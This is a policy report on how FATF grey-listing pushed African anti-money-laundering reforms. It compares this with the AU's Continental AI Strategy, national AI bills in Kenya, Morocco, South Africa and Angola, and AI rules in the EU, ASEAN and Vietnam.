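FATF has only about 40 members and reaches other countries through nine regional bodies. The Eastern and Southern Africa Anti-Money Laundering Group (ESAAMLG) covers most of eastern and southern Africa, and GIABA, an ECOWAS agency, covers west Africa. Central and north African states have their own bodies.

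*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how each country's peers evaluate it. A team of about five foreign experts, including specialists in law, finance and policing, spends about ten working days in the country. The team and the government then argue over the draft report for at least 27 more weeks, and the full membership decides the final text. The published report grades the country's laws against each of the 40 Recommendations and gives 11 more grades for how well the system works in practice.

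A country with poor enough grades usually gets a year to improve. If it does not, FATF can put it on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. The government agrees to an action plan with deadlines and reports on its progress. FATF updates the list every February, June and October. A separate black list is for countries FATF considers uncooperative, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

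When FATF grey-lists a country, foreign banks impose the penalty. FATF cannot fine anyone, and the listing does not itself restrict any transaction. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that many banks rate countries in automated compliance systems, which they typically update only when FATF publishes its list. A bank may then hold a payment for longer, ask for more documents, or stop dealing with banks in the listed country.

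Some governments give these lists legal force. According to Finance in Africa, EU law treats grey-listed countries as high-risk and makes European banks run extra checks on customers from those countries. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that Britain has relaxed its rules, which since 30 June 2026 have required automatic extra checks only for black-listed countries. British firms must still run extra checks wherever they judge the risk to be high.

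### South Africa, 2019 to 2025

South Africa joined FATF in 2003 and was its only African member for the next two decades. Evaluators led by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) visited in late 2019. Their October 2021 report graded South Africa in the bottom two of four grades on 20 of the 40 Recommendations, the threshold for a review, and no better than moderate on any of the 11 measures of practical results.

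South Africa already had a statute and a regulator when the evaluators arrived. Its main law dated from 2001, and in 2014 the Reserve Bank had fined the four largest banks a total of R125 million for weak controls. The country would have passed all three tests for an enforced national law. The evaluators criticised it for problems those tests do not cover. Prosecutors had brought few cases of serious money laundering despite large-scale corruption at state companies, and the authorities often could not find out who really owned a company or trust.

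South Africa had until October 2022 to respond. In August the government sent Parliament a bill amending five statutes on financial intelligence, companies, trusts, non-profit organisations and financial regulation. The president signed it in December, along with changes to the counter-terrorism law. The bill became law in about four months, whereas the data protection bill had taken four years.

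FATF grey-listed South Africa anyway, on 24 February 2023. The new statutes addressed much of the criticism of its laws but had not yet produced results, so most of the 22 items in the action plan concerned the use of legal powers. For example, South Africa had to obtain accurate ownership information, punish those who withheld it, and show a sustained rise in investigations and prosecutions of complex money laundering. By February 2025 it had completed 20 items. The last two, both about investigations and prosecutions, took until June. An inspection team visited in July, and FATF removed the country from the list on 24 October 2025. The EU removed it from its own high-risk list with effect from 29 January 2026, according to Moonstone's *Out of the grey, not yet in the clear* (2026).

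In *From grey listing to delisting* (2026), the law firm ENS, which sells compliance services, describes the result as a "sweeping overhaul" of the financial crime framework. That seems fair for the laws, but enforcement is less secure. The next evaluation is due to conclude in October 2027, and Schutters (2026) stresses in *We checked — here’s how SA is staying off the FATF grey list* that it will test real enforcement as well as laws. Peyper (2026) reports in *SA faces tougher FATF review as Madlanga allegations mount* that the National Treasury has warned that weak policing could count against the country. Goko (2026), in *South Africa risks return to money-laundering grey list*, describes a significant risk of relisting because anti-corruption reforms have stalled.

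### Twelve African states on the list

South Africa, Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria left the grey list at the same meeting, after completing their action plans (FATF, 2025). Twelve African states were on the list when that meeting began, and eight of them were off it by the end of October 2026.

| State | Listed | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | February 2021 | October 2025 |
| South Sudan | June 2021 | Still listed |
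| DR Congo | October 2022 | October 2026 |
| Mozambique | October 2022 | October 2025 |
| Nigeria | February 2023 | October 2025 |
| South Africa | February 2023 | October 2025 |
| Cameroon | June 2023 | Still listed |
| Kenya | February 2024 | Still listed |
| Namibia | February 2024 | By June 2026 |
| Algeria | October 2024 | By June 2026 |
| Angola | October 2024 | Still listed |
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | October 2026 |

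The entries for Algeria and Namibia come from comparing FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) with its *grey list* (June 2026). Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports the last two removals. The eight jurisdictions that left the list had been on it for a median of 32 months.

Nigeria's experience shows that a deadline can push a legislature to act. In October 2002, FATF threatened Nigeria, which was on an earlier blacklist, with countermeasures from mid-December. Nigeria amended its money-laundering law just before the deadline. It passed three more statutes in May 2022, after a critical GIABA evaluation, but as in South Africa, new laws alone did not prevent grey-listing, which came nine months later.

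Kenya, for all its data protection decisions, is still on the list, so strength in one field need not carry over to another.

### What listing does to capital flows

Governments act as though listing is expensive. Economists disagree about whether it is.

The largest estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper covering 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. They find that grey-listing cuts capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows, such as bank loans, each fall by about 3%.

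Lagarda and Verastegui, writing for the Inter-American Development Bank, estimate an effect no more than a third as large. Across 86 countries, 45 of them listed at some point, they find that inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For an economy the size of South Africa's, with output of roughly $100 billion a quarter, that would mean $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion less each quarter. As a check, they compare flows just before and just after FATF publishes its decision and find a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The two methods could be wrong for different reasons, so their agreement makes the lower estimate the better guide.

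*FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) finds that listing had no effect on bank inflows or cross-border portfolio investment. It re-examines a 2019 study by the political scientist Julia Morse, which found that bank inflows dropped by around 15% after listing. Morse's analysis left out every observation with a missing control variable, such as a growth or trade figure, which cut the number of listed countries from 47 to 10. When Case-Ruchala and Nance restored all 47, the effect on bank inflows was no longer distinguishable from zero.

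They had to drop the control variables to bring the missing countries back, so some other influence on investment in those countries could be hiding a real loss. They reply that the controls had made little difference among the original ten. But they consider those ten unrepresentative, so this doesn't show that the controls would make little difference among the other 37.

Payment records suggest that listing modestly reduces payments, mainly incoming ones. Kida and Paetzold summarise an analysis of messages between banks from 2004 to 2014, which found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments, with no consistent change in the number they sent. Lagarda and Verastegui also find a clearer fall in inflows than in outflows. Some of the missing money may still arrive through money-transfer firms or cryptocurrencies, which their data do not cover.

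Country figures warrant more caution. Finance in Africa reports that foreign direct investment in Nigeria fell about 75% from a year earlier, to $29.8 million, in the second quarter of 2024. But the naira lost most of its value over the same period, which would have scared off investors even without a grey list.

The cost that lawmakers expect from a FATF listing may influence them more than the actual cost. South Africa's Parliament amended five statutes before FATF had listed the country, so no investor had yet left because of a listing. Case-Ruchala and Nance note that scholars also attribute part of FATF's influence to embarrassment and peer pressure. If the financial threat is largely a belief, though, it could fade as ministers learn that little happens after a listing, and Britain's change to its rules gives them another reason to doubt it.

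### What critics object to

Critics say the system rewards paperwork. Lagarda and Verastegui cite researchers who argue that listing can trap developing economies in economically costly cycles of superficial compliance, and they caution that their own results are not evidence that money laundering fell. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds, but add that such figures leave out the crimes the rules deter, which are hard to count.

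FATF has partly conceded this point. The evaluation round that began in 2025 gives more weight to results, and South Africa had to show more prosecutions of complex cases before it could leave the grey list. A government can still increase prosecutions without catching the most powerful offenders, but that is harder than copying a statute.

In Lagarda and Verastegui's data, the losses are concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Even after a country corrects its faults and leaves the list, inflows recover only 40% to 70% of what they lost, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria to review its own members, rich countries, and countries with large financial sectors first, and to give the least developed countries up to two years to improve before listing them.

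Charities also complain about grey-listing. Just Security describes donors and commercial banks that treat a whole grey-listed country as high-risk and slow or stop payments to groups there. Laws passed to satisfy FATF can also burden charities directly. South Africa's 2022 bill at first required every non-profit organisation to register, until protests led Parliament to limit the duty to those that work or send money abroad.

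FATF responds by telling banks not to cut off entire classes of customers or disrupt humanitarian funds and remittances, an instruction that Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, repeats in *International cooperation*. This response is weak because a bank loses only a small fee by refusing a charity's transfer but risks a large fine by letting terrorist money through.

The hardest objection to answer is that the countries that write the rules may escape listing. Afronomicslaw's *Grey-Listing, Global Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and the Classic Divide* points out that the United States, Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan are among the leading suppliers of financial secrecy, but none has been listed. Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024), in *Do Things Fall Apart?*, note that little research exists on politics and bias in listing decisions. However, according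 to Lawfare, Morse found at least eighteen official US allies on the grey list and argues that technical procedures limit what any one member can do. Monaco was on the list until October 2026. This is good evidence that the United States cannot protect its allies from listing, but it does not show that the largest financial centres face the same risk as Mozambique.

### Two parliaments, two texts

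Mozambique and Namibia allow the clearest comparison between FATF's standards and the AU's own texts. Both joined the Malabo Convention but still lack the data protection law it requires. FATF's standards create no treaty obligation, but Mozambique replaced its money-laundering law within ten months of being listed, and both countries worked their way off the list within three years.

Money-laundering rules did have a head start, since finance ministries and central banks care about them and both countries already had statutes to amend. But the two texts also differ in what happens to a government that does nothing. Malabo provides for little beyond monitoring reports, whereas FATF sends inspectors, lists the gaps, and publishes the results, which banks may act on. FATF's pressure also continues after parliament passes the law, whereas the incentive from the free trade agreement weakened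 after ratification. A text with no legal force can change national law, and some of its enforcement, when outsiders measure non-compliance and governments expect a penalty for it.

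## The African Union's AI strategy and national AI laws

The Continental AI Strategy of July 2024 sets out what African governments should do about AI, but it does not provide for inspections, and a government that ignores it loses no money. Since its adoption, more governments have written AI strategies and several legislatures have received AI bills. By July 2026, none of the nine African countries in the most detailed recent survey had passed a comprehensive AI law.

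### What the Strategy asks of governments

Ministers on the African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) at a session in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024. Most of its fifteen areas of action concern increasing the benefits of AI through skills, data, computing power, start-ups, and uses in farming, health and schools. The strategy recommends that governments write national AI strategies, train specialists, raise money, support start-ups, and develop regulation for the safety and security of advanced systems.

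The strategy's governance chapter recommends that governments first enforce, and where necessary amend, their existing laws on data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection and competition. They should then look for gaps, such as missing rules for AI used as a medical device. The AU would help them set up independent bodies to oversee AI, enforce standards and give redress to people it harms. It would also create a regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build large new AI systems, though the strategy cannot give the board the legal power to refuse them.

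The AU strategy's timetable runs to 2030. In 2025 and 2026, the AU and its members were to write national strategies, set up governance bodies and find money. A review follows in 2027, and work on the core projects starts only in 2028. The strategy proposes a regional fund, a financing plan and two forums on paying for AI by 2030, but does not specify amounts.

The Strategy creates no legal duties and sets no deadline for any individual state. The AU plans a readiness index and an online dashboard, but governments are to evaluate their own progress and face no consequence if they report nothing. Member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for domesticating the Strategy, which they are to do by writing national strategies. A government can therefore do the main thing the AU asks without passing a law.

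### Why the AU wrote it

The Strategy's origins help explain these gaps. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) traces the Strategy to a 2019 meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, where African technology ministers asked for a working group on AI. The group first met in February 2021, with Egypt as chair, but then showed little sign of progress. The AU wrote most of the text between April and July 2024, while UN members were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement adopted that September.

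Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chairperson of the AU Commission, told the ministers that the Strategy and a companion text, the African Digital Compact, would "serve as advocacy instruments" in those negotiations. In its decision, the Council asked member states to support the implementation of both texts. Its other two requests to them concerned lobbying at the UN and in other global talks.

The Strategy has a chapter on regulation and a plan for monitoring, so Yilma and Wodajo go a little too far in concluding that it can hardly count as a governance instrument. But if its drafters were writing mainly for diplomats in New York, they had little reason to argue over deadlines and reporting duties that would have slowed agreement.

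The African Union's strategy also doesn't set out a clear way for its recommendations to become national law. It advises African governments to consider good practice elsewhere, citing the EU's AI Act, a Canadian act and a British regulation as examples. As Yilma and Wodajo point out, Canada had not enacted its bill and Britain had not formally introduced a regulation, so only the EU example was law.

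### National strategies before and after July 2024

In July 2024 the African Union counted six members with a stand-alone AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, written after a workshop with officials from 12 African states, has a fuller list of 17 countries as of April 2026. Morocco has since joined them with a roadmap to 2030, bringing the total to 18, a third of the AU's members.

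The table gives the OECD's year for each country's first strategy. Zimbabwe appears under both 2023 and 2026 and is counted in 2023. The adoption rate is calculated the same way as for data protection statutes.

| Period | First strategies | State-years without one | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | 2 | 216 | 0.9% a year |
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 104 | 5.8% a year |
| 2024 | 4 | 47 | 8.5% a year |
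| 2025 | 5 | 43 | 11.6% a year |

The rate in 2025 was twice that of 2022 and 2023, but it had been climbing before the AU acted. With so few events, a rise at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five. Some dates are also doubtful. The AU lists an Algerian strategy from 2021, and the OECD lists one from 2024 that another survey treats as a draft.

AI policymaking increased worldwide after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The monitoring service Digital Policy Alert recorded 257 regulatory developments on AI in the 35 months before the release and 3,305 in the 44 months after it, about ten times as many per month. African governments would very probably have written more strategies in these years even if the AU had done nothing.

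### Bills and agencies, but no comprehensive law

*Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) surveys nine countries as of July 2026. The table combines its findings with Yilma and Wodajo's account of Ethiopia.

| Country | Strategy or policy | AI bill | AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Draft | None listed | Advisory council |
| Egypt | Strategy to 2030 | None listed | National council |
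| Ethiopia | Policy, 2024 | Draft law | National institute |
| Ghana | Strategy to 2035 | Draft, not yet in parliament | Announced, not operating |
| Kenya | Strategy to 2030 | In the Senate | Proposed in the bill |
| Morocco | Roadmap to 2030 | One in each chamber | Proposed in both bills |
| Nigeria | Strategy to 2029 | At least three | Research centre; regulator proposed |
| Rwanda | Policy, 2023 | None listed | Agency approved |
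| South Africa | Draft withdrawn | None listed | Proposed in the withdrawn draft |

The survey leaves out 46 states, so one of them could have an AI statute that it missed. A lack of laws after two years is not unusual, judging by earlier regional texts. Two years after ECOWAS adopted its binding data act, only one of the eleven members that had no data statute when it was adopted had passed one.

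Some governments have set up AI agencies faster than they have passed AI laws. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)* describes a shift from writing strategies to building institutions, and cites the national AI agency that Rwanda's cabinet approved in mid-2026. Such agencies are not necessarily regulators, and Rwanda's is meant to promote AI. Ethiopia's institute has a mandate both to develop and market its own AI products and to regulate private companies' research, so it could end up regulating its competitors.

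A few binding rules already cover AI in particular industries. Mauritius has had rules for AI-based investment advice since 2021, three years before the Continental Strategy. Nigeria's central bank adopted standards in June 2025 that will require banks and payment companies to run automated anti-money-laundering systems from March 2028. Independent reviewers must check any AI models in those systems every year for accuracy, fairness and bias. The bank adopted this requirement, one of the firmest AI duties in Africa, while Nigeria was on the grey list of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that was already assessing the country's controls on money laundering.

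### Kenya: a senator's bill and a ministry's policy

Kenya published its AI strategy in March 2025, and its AI bill reached the Senate in February 2026. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) describes the bill, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu. An AI commissioner would register and audit AI systems and investigate complaints. A separate authority would set standards and supervise trials of new products, and a committee would advise the government. Offenders would face fines of up to 5 million shillings or a percentage of turnover, and up to two years in prison for offences such as harmful deepfakes.

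The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October, arguing that its fines, criminal liability and paperwork would drive local developers out of a young market. The concern is reasonable for a start-up with a handful of staff but much weaker for a large company, because the fine of 5 million shillings is no higher than the low cap in Kenya's data protection act.

Kenya's technology ministry was meanwhile preparing its own policy on AI and other emerging technologies, and it opened the draft to public comment in July 2026 (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). On 4 December, Whitehead's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026) reported that the committee wanted the Senate to drop the AI bill and wait for that policy. The full Senate could still decide otherwise, but a bill that lacks the committee's support and competes with a ministry's plans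 has poor prospects.

Kenya's data protection law also began with a bill that was not enacted, ten years before the act passed. Kenya now has a working data regulator and a published AI strategy, so an AI law may well take less time.

### Morocco: two bills in two chambers

Morocco's main bill, in the House of Representatives, would ban AI systems that pose unacceptable risks and set design and testing requirements for the companies that provide AI. It would require authorisation for anyone using AI in critical infrastructure and create a national committee on the use of AI. A second bill, in the House of Councillors, would create a national agency for AI governance. Parliament would have to reconcile the two bodies or choose between them.

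Yilma and Wodajo observe that Morocco started drafting AI legislation without first adopting a strategy. The AU recommends the opposite order, yet Morocco got further with legislation than most of the states that followed that recommendation, although neither of its bills had become law by July 2026.

### South Africa: a policy with invented sources

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in early spring 2026, and the government gazetted it on 10 April for two months of public comment. The draft proposed an AI commission, an ethics board and a regulatory authority. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list contained fictitious sources. He said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free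 (hopefully)*, attributes the failure to the use of AI in the drafting.

The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the text (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). Malatsi has promised the cabinet a new draft by March 2027. That is months later than the government first said (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026), and public comment will begin only afterwards. The mistake has therefore delayed the policy by about a year.

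Parliament has little say in the meantime. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that the officials rewriting the policy told a parliamentary committee in November that they had no mandate to brief it. The committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI act. If the government insists on finishing its policy first, a bill is unlikely before 2028.

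South Africa's parliament moved much faster when it was trying to stay off the Financial Action Task Force's grey list, but no outside deadline has applied to the country's AI policy.

### Angola: AI rules inside a data protection law

In March 2025 Angola's data protection agency opened a consultation on a revision of the country's 2011 data law. The revision includes a section on AI, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes provisions that go well beyond the single article on automated decisions found in most African data laws.

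- A lender that relies on a credit score would have to explain the algorithm and the criteria, and tell applicants when a credit report led to a refusal.
- People could ask for an explanation of an AI system's decision, challenge it, and demand that a human take part.
- The draft prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerable people or profile them in a discriminatory way.
- Copying personal data without permission, including by scraping it from websites, would be a crime, with doubled penalties where the offender did it for money or bypassed security.

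The main advantage of this approach is that the regulator already exists and has fined a large company. If parliament adopts these provisions, the regulator could apply them without waiting for a president to appoint a new commission or a finance ministry to fund one.

Other countries are also turning to data protection rules to govern AI. A Nigerian directive in force since September 2025 requires organisations that use AI on personal data to test their tools before deployment, monitor them afterwards, and stop using them if they cannot reduce the risks enough. Ghana's draft data protection bill would require automated decisions to be explainable and open to challenge. Credit scoring is an obvious first target for such rules. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* (2026) cites an audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa,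 which found that one large Nigerian lender approved women's loans 23% less often than men's, although women had a 17% better repayment record.

But data protection law covers only the handling of personal data. It would do little about an AI system that helps someone write malware, or one that fails while controlling a power grid.

### How far governments have carried out their plans

*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Shehu and Onunwa, 2025) scored twenty African countries on how far they had moved from strategy to delivery by October 2025. It used twelve criteria, three each for policy design, capacity to implement, governance, and foreign engagement, with a maximum of 24 points. Egypt and Ethiopia scored 20 each, and Kenya and Mauritius scored 19 each.

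Funding for AI strategies varies more than the scores suggest. Kenya has committed about $1.1 billion to its strategy by 2030, mainly for infrastructure, while Ethiopia's AI institute received about $7.7 million in the 2025 budget, a 42% increase. Egypt set targets for one, three and five years but gave no budget lines. Shehu and Onunwa found that few strategies across the twenty countries were backed by budgets, laws or monitoring.

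The index is a poor guide to regulation. Legal frameworks are only one of its twelve criteria, so a country with no AI law could score 22. Egypt and Ethiopia earned the top scores without one. The scores show which governments are investing in AI and following their own plans, but they probably don't help much in predicting which government will be the first to fine a company.

### What the regional blocs have done

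ECOWAS has the most advanced plans for governing AI. Its digital strategy for 2024 to 2029 treats AI as a theme across every field, and in January 2026 it adopted a resolution to develop a regional AI governance framework covering biased algorithms, job losses and false information. ECOWAS could make the framework a binding Supplementary Act or leave it as guidance. Its revised data act took 20 months to go from expert approval to adoption, so a binding AI act is unlikely before 2028.

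Officials from the EAC, SADC and ECCAS contributed to the Continental Strategy. Under the strategy, the blocs' main tasks are to raise awareness, help find money and support member states.

At the continental level, governments have mostly added more soft law. AUDA-NEPAD published an AI roadmap in February 2025, and almost every AU member signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence that April. The signatories promised national policies in line with the Continental Strategy and supported an African AI council, a fund and a scientific panel. Yilma and Wodajo see little novelty in the panel, because UN members had already agreed to create a global one. In April 2026 the AU's Peace and Security Council affirmed Africa's sovereign right to use AI for peace and development. The exception to this soft law is the Digital Trade Protocol, a binding agreement that requires its parties to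 develop governance frameworks for emerging technologies, but it is not yet in force.

### New statutes or existing laws

Several writers want governments to legislate soon. JURIST's *AI Sovereignty in South Africa* (2026) compares AI infrastructure without law to "a foundation without walls". Shehu and Onunwa recommend putting AI strategies into law so that they outlast a change of government. Yilma and Wodajo warn in *Strategy as Governance* that African policymakers will be settling for less than other regions unless they follow their strategies with robust governance.

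In June 2026 Yilma returned to the question with another technology law scholar, Grace Mutung'u, in an article republished by allAfrica (2026). They have no doubt that Africa needs AI legislation, but they object to how governments are drafting it. They ask whether the continent needs more digital laws when existing ones are largely unenforced, and they criticise governments for copying the EU. Kenya's and Ethiopia's bills both sort AI systems by risk and ban the most dangerous, as the EU's act does. Yilma and Mutung'u argue that laws written for mature markets and well-funded regulators fit poorly where regulators are weak and few people can use their legal rights. They say governments should first establish how companies and public services in their own countries use AI, and whom it harms.

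Most African data protection regulators have yet to publish a penalty, which strongly supports the worry about enforcement. The evidence that copying Europe is the reason is much weaker. Nearly all African data protection laws draw on European models, so copying cannot explain why a few regulators, such as Kenya's, punish offenders and the others do not. Differences in money, staff and independence explain this better.

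The OECD recommends that governments assess their existing laws before drafting new ones, and suggests that strengthening enforcement may achieve more than creating new institutions where regulators lack capacity. The Continental Strategy recommends a similar first step. This approach also suits governments that don't want to act and companies that want to avoid regulation.

The choice between a statute and a regulator is less stark than the debate suggests, because a regulator needs a statute to give it authority, as Nigeria's dispute over its 2019 data regulation showed. Amending a statute that a working regulator already enforces, as Angola proposes, answers most of the objections on both sides. However, only about eight countries have such a regulator, and even they would need further measures for AI risks that don't involve personal data.

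### What the Strategy changed

The best evidence on the Strategy's influence is which governments were already working on AI policy when the AU adopted it. Besides the six countries with strategies, the AU named ten others that had taken significant steps towards AI policies and institutions, including Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritania, Morocco and Nigeria. Of the 18 states that now have a strategy, only Côte d'Ivoire, Lesotho, Libya, Zambia and Zimbabwe are in neither group and have a strategy that may date from after July 2024. The AU's Strategy could therefore have started the process in at most five countries, and probably in fewer.

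The AU strategy may have sped up some of the other national strategies, or given officials an argument to use with their finance ministries. Nigeria's strategy, published fourteen months after the AU's, refers to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, an American framework for managing AI risk and the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. With these models available, Nigeria did not need the AU's strategy to write its own.

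National AI bills draw little on the African Union's Strategy. Adaramola's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* places Angola, Egypt, Kenya and Morocco among the countries that have taken positions similar to the EU's. The Strategy recommends risk-based regulation, but it also names the EU's act as an example, so a government could just as easily work directly from the act.

Wording copied from a regional text, like the title of Liberia's data protection bill, can show that the text influenced a national bill. Similar evidence may never appear for AI, because the Strategy includes a plan to develop model legislation later but no draft clauses that a parliament could copy.

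## AI rules in the European Union, Southeast Asia and the Council of Europe

Three regional AI texts from outside Africa are about as old as the Continental AI Strategy but differ greatly in legal force. The EU's AI Act applies directly in 27 countries, the Council of Europe's convention binds only the states that ratify it, and Southeast Asia's guide is voluntary. Their first two years can be used to test the African finding that a binding text does not reliably lead to more national action than a voluntary one.

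### The EU AI Act and its missing authorities

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 without needing ratification or national statutes. It bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Commission supervises those models through its AI Office, and national authorities enforce most of the rest.

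Each EU government had until 2 August 2025 to name two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority investigates AI systems on sale and can demand source code, order corrections and impose penalties. A notifying authority approves the bodies that test and certify some high-risk systems. Governments also had to set their rules on fines by that date, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026).

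*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) reports that only Denmark and Lithuania had legally designated their authorities by the deadline. A week earlier, 21 governments had not yet put a bill before parliament, and 13 had not announced which bodies they would choose.

By 17 June 2026, nine EU member states had named both kinds of authority, according to a tracker run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Another twelve had a draft law, an announcement or one authority. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither kind.

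Other counts differ because they measure different things. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted eight national contact points on the European Commission's official list in March. That list, in *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marked three of these as awaiting final adoption and left out Denmark, whose law had been in force since the deadline. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, mapped 72 bodies across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway by September, but included Austrian and Belgian bodies that the June tracker did not list as appointed.

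The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives the broadest count, which includes regulators that already supervise particular sectors, and concludes that governments met their duty. The strict count of nine is the most useful for comparison with Africa, because a European company could contest an order from an agency whose powers are still in a draft law, much as companies in Nigeria contested the 2019 data regulation.

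### Why governments were late

Pinto gives three reasons for the delays. Ministries argued over how to divide the powers, as in France. Legislatures were slow. Luxembourg's bill, introduced in December 2024, was still a draft 18 months later. Elections interrupted the work, as in Germany, where the cabinet did not adopt a bill until February 2026.

Spain set up a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act, but the law completing its national arrangements was still a draft in June 2026.

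Poverty cannot explain these delays, because some of Europe's richest states were among the latest. Comoros had a much longer delay, going more than four years without setting up its data protection authority. But part of any such delay is probably the time governments normally take to divide powers between ministries.

Most EU governments gave their AI Act duties to existing bodies. Ireland named 15 of them, while Cyprus gave every role to its communications commissioner. Hungary named a government minister as its market surveillance authority, although the Act requires authorities to work independently and impartially. The Malabo Convention bars ministers from sitting on data protection authorities.

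European governments disagreed about whether data protection regulators should also police AI. Among the 14 national plans that Pinto examined in July 2025, nine gave the data regulator a role and five gave it none. One reason a German draft gave for excluding data regulators was that they focus mainly on fundamental rights, which it presented as a barrier to innovation. Germany's data regulators called the plan a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". A similar argument could arise in Angola or Kenya if the data regulator takes on AI.

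The Commission can take a state that misses a deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, and it has taken the first step of that procedure quickly before. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, required each state to name a coordinator by 17 February 2024. According to Lacourt (2024), in *European Commission sends letter of formal notice to six member states*, the Commission opened cases against six states less than ten weeks later. Estonia, Poland and Slovakia had not named a coordinator. All three were also late with their AI authorities, but so were 15 other states.

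The Commission has moved more slowly on the AI Act. After the deadline, 31 organisations complained in an open letter, published by the digital rights group epicenter.works, that "almost no Member State" had met its duties, and asked for immediate action. In April 2026, eight months after the deadline, the Commission still said on its website only that it "may" start infringement cases.

### Postponed rules and no fines

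In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, weeks before most of them were due to apply. Rules for systems used in fields such as hiring and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Kenya's and Ethiopia's bills follow the EU's risk tiers, so they are modelled on a system that the EU has not yet operated in full.

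The delay also meant that it mattered less if a government had no authority in place, because there were fewer rules to enforce. Binding law did not prevent the delay, because the EU's legislators set the dates and could move them.

No authority is known to have fined anyone under the AI Act. The surveys of national enforcement track authorities rather than fines, so they could have missed a small penalty, but the first fine under such a prominent law would almost certainly have made the news.

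The rules for general-purpose models do not depend on national governments, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). No African regional body has comparable powers over companies.

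Central enforcement still needs staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Two months later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Kenya's data protection regulator also started short of staff but went on to build Africa's fullest enforcement record, so a slow first year does not predict much.

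### The ASEAN guide and Viet Nam's law

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which now has eleven members, published its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The guide is voluntary and written mainly for organisations that develop or use AI. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability, and advises on how closely people should supervise an AI system. It draws heavily on a model framework that Singapore published in 2019, much as the ECOWAS data act drew on Senegal's law.

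Viet Nam's National Assembly passed the region's first comprehensive AI law on 10 December 2025, 22 months after the guide, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Lawyers trace the law's content to the EU, although the timing would also fit a regional influence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes many of its concepts as lifted from the EU's act. *Vietnam's first standalone AI law*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, treats it as a clear case of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of countries outside the EU to adopt EU rules. Hogan Lovells also sees the EU's conceptual influence, but says the law reflects national priorities too, including more state oversight.

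The government's priorities best explain why Viet Nam legislated so early. It wants the country to become a regional technology power and has invested heavily in AI and semiconductors. In mid-2025 it passed a law on the digital technology industry that included a short set of AI principles. IAPP reports that within three months the government had expedited a draft of a separate AI law to replace those principles. Viet Nam is also a one-party state, so a bill the leadership wants is unlikely to stall in the legislature for years, as Kenya's data protection bills did.

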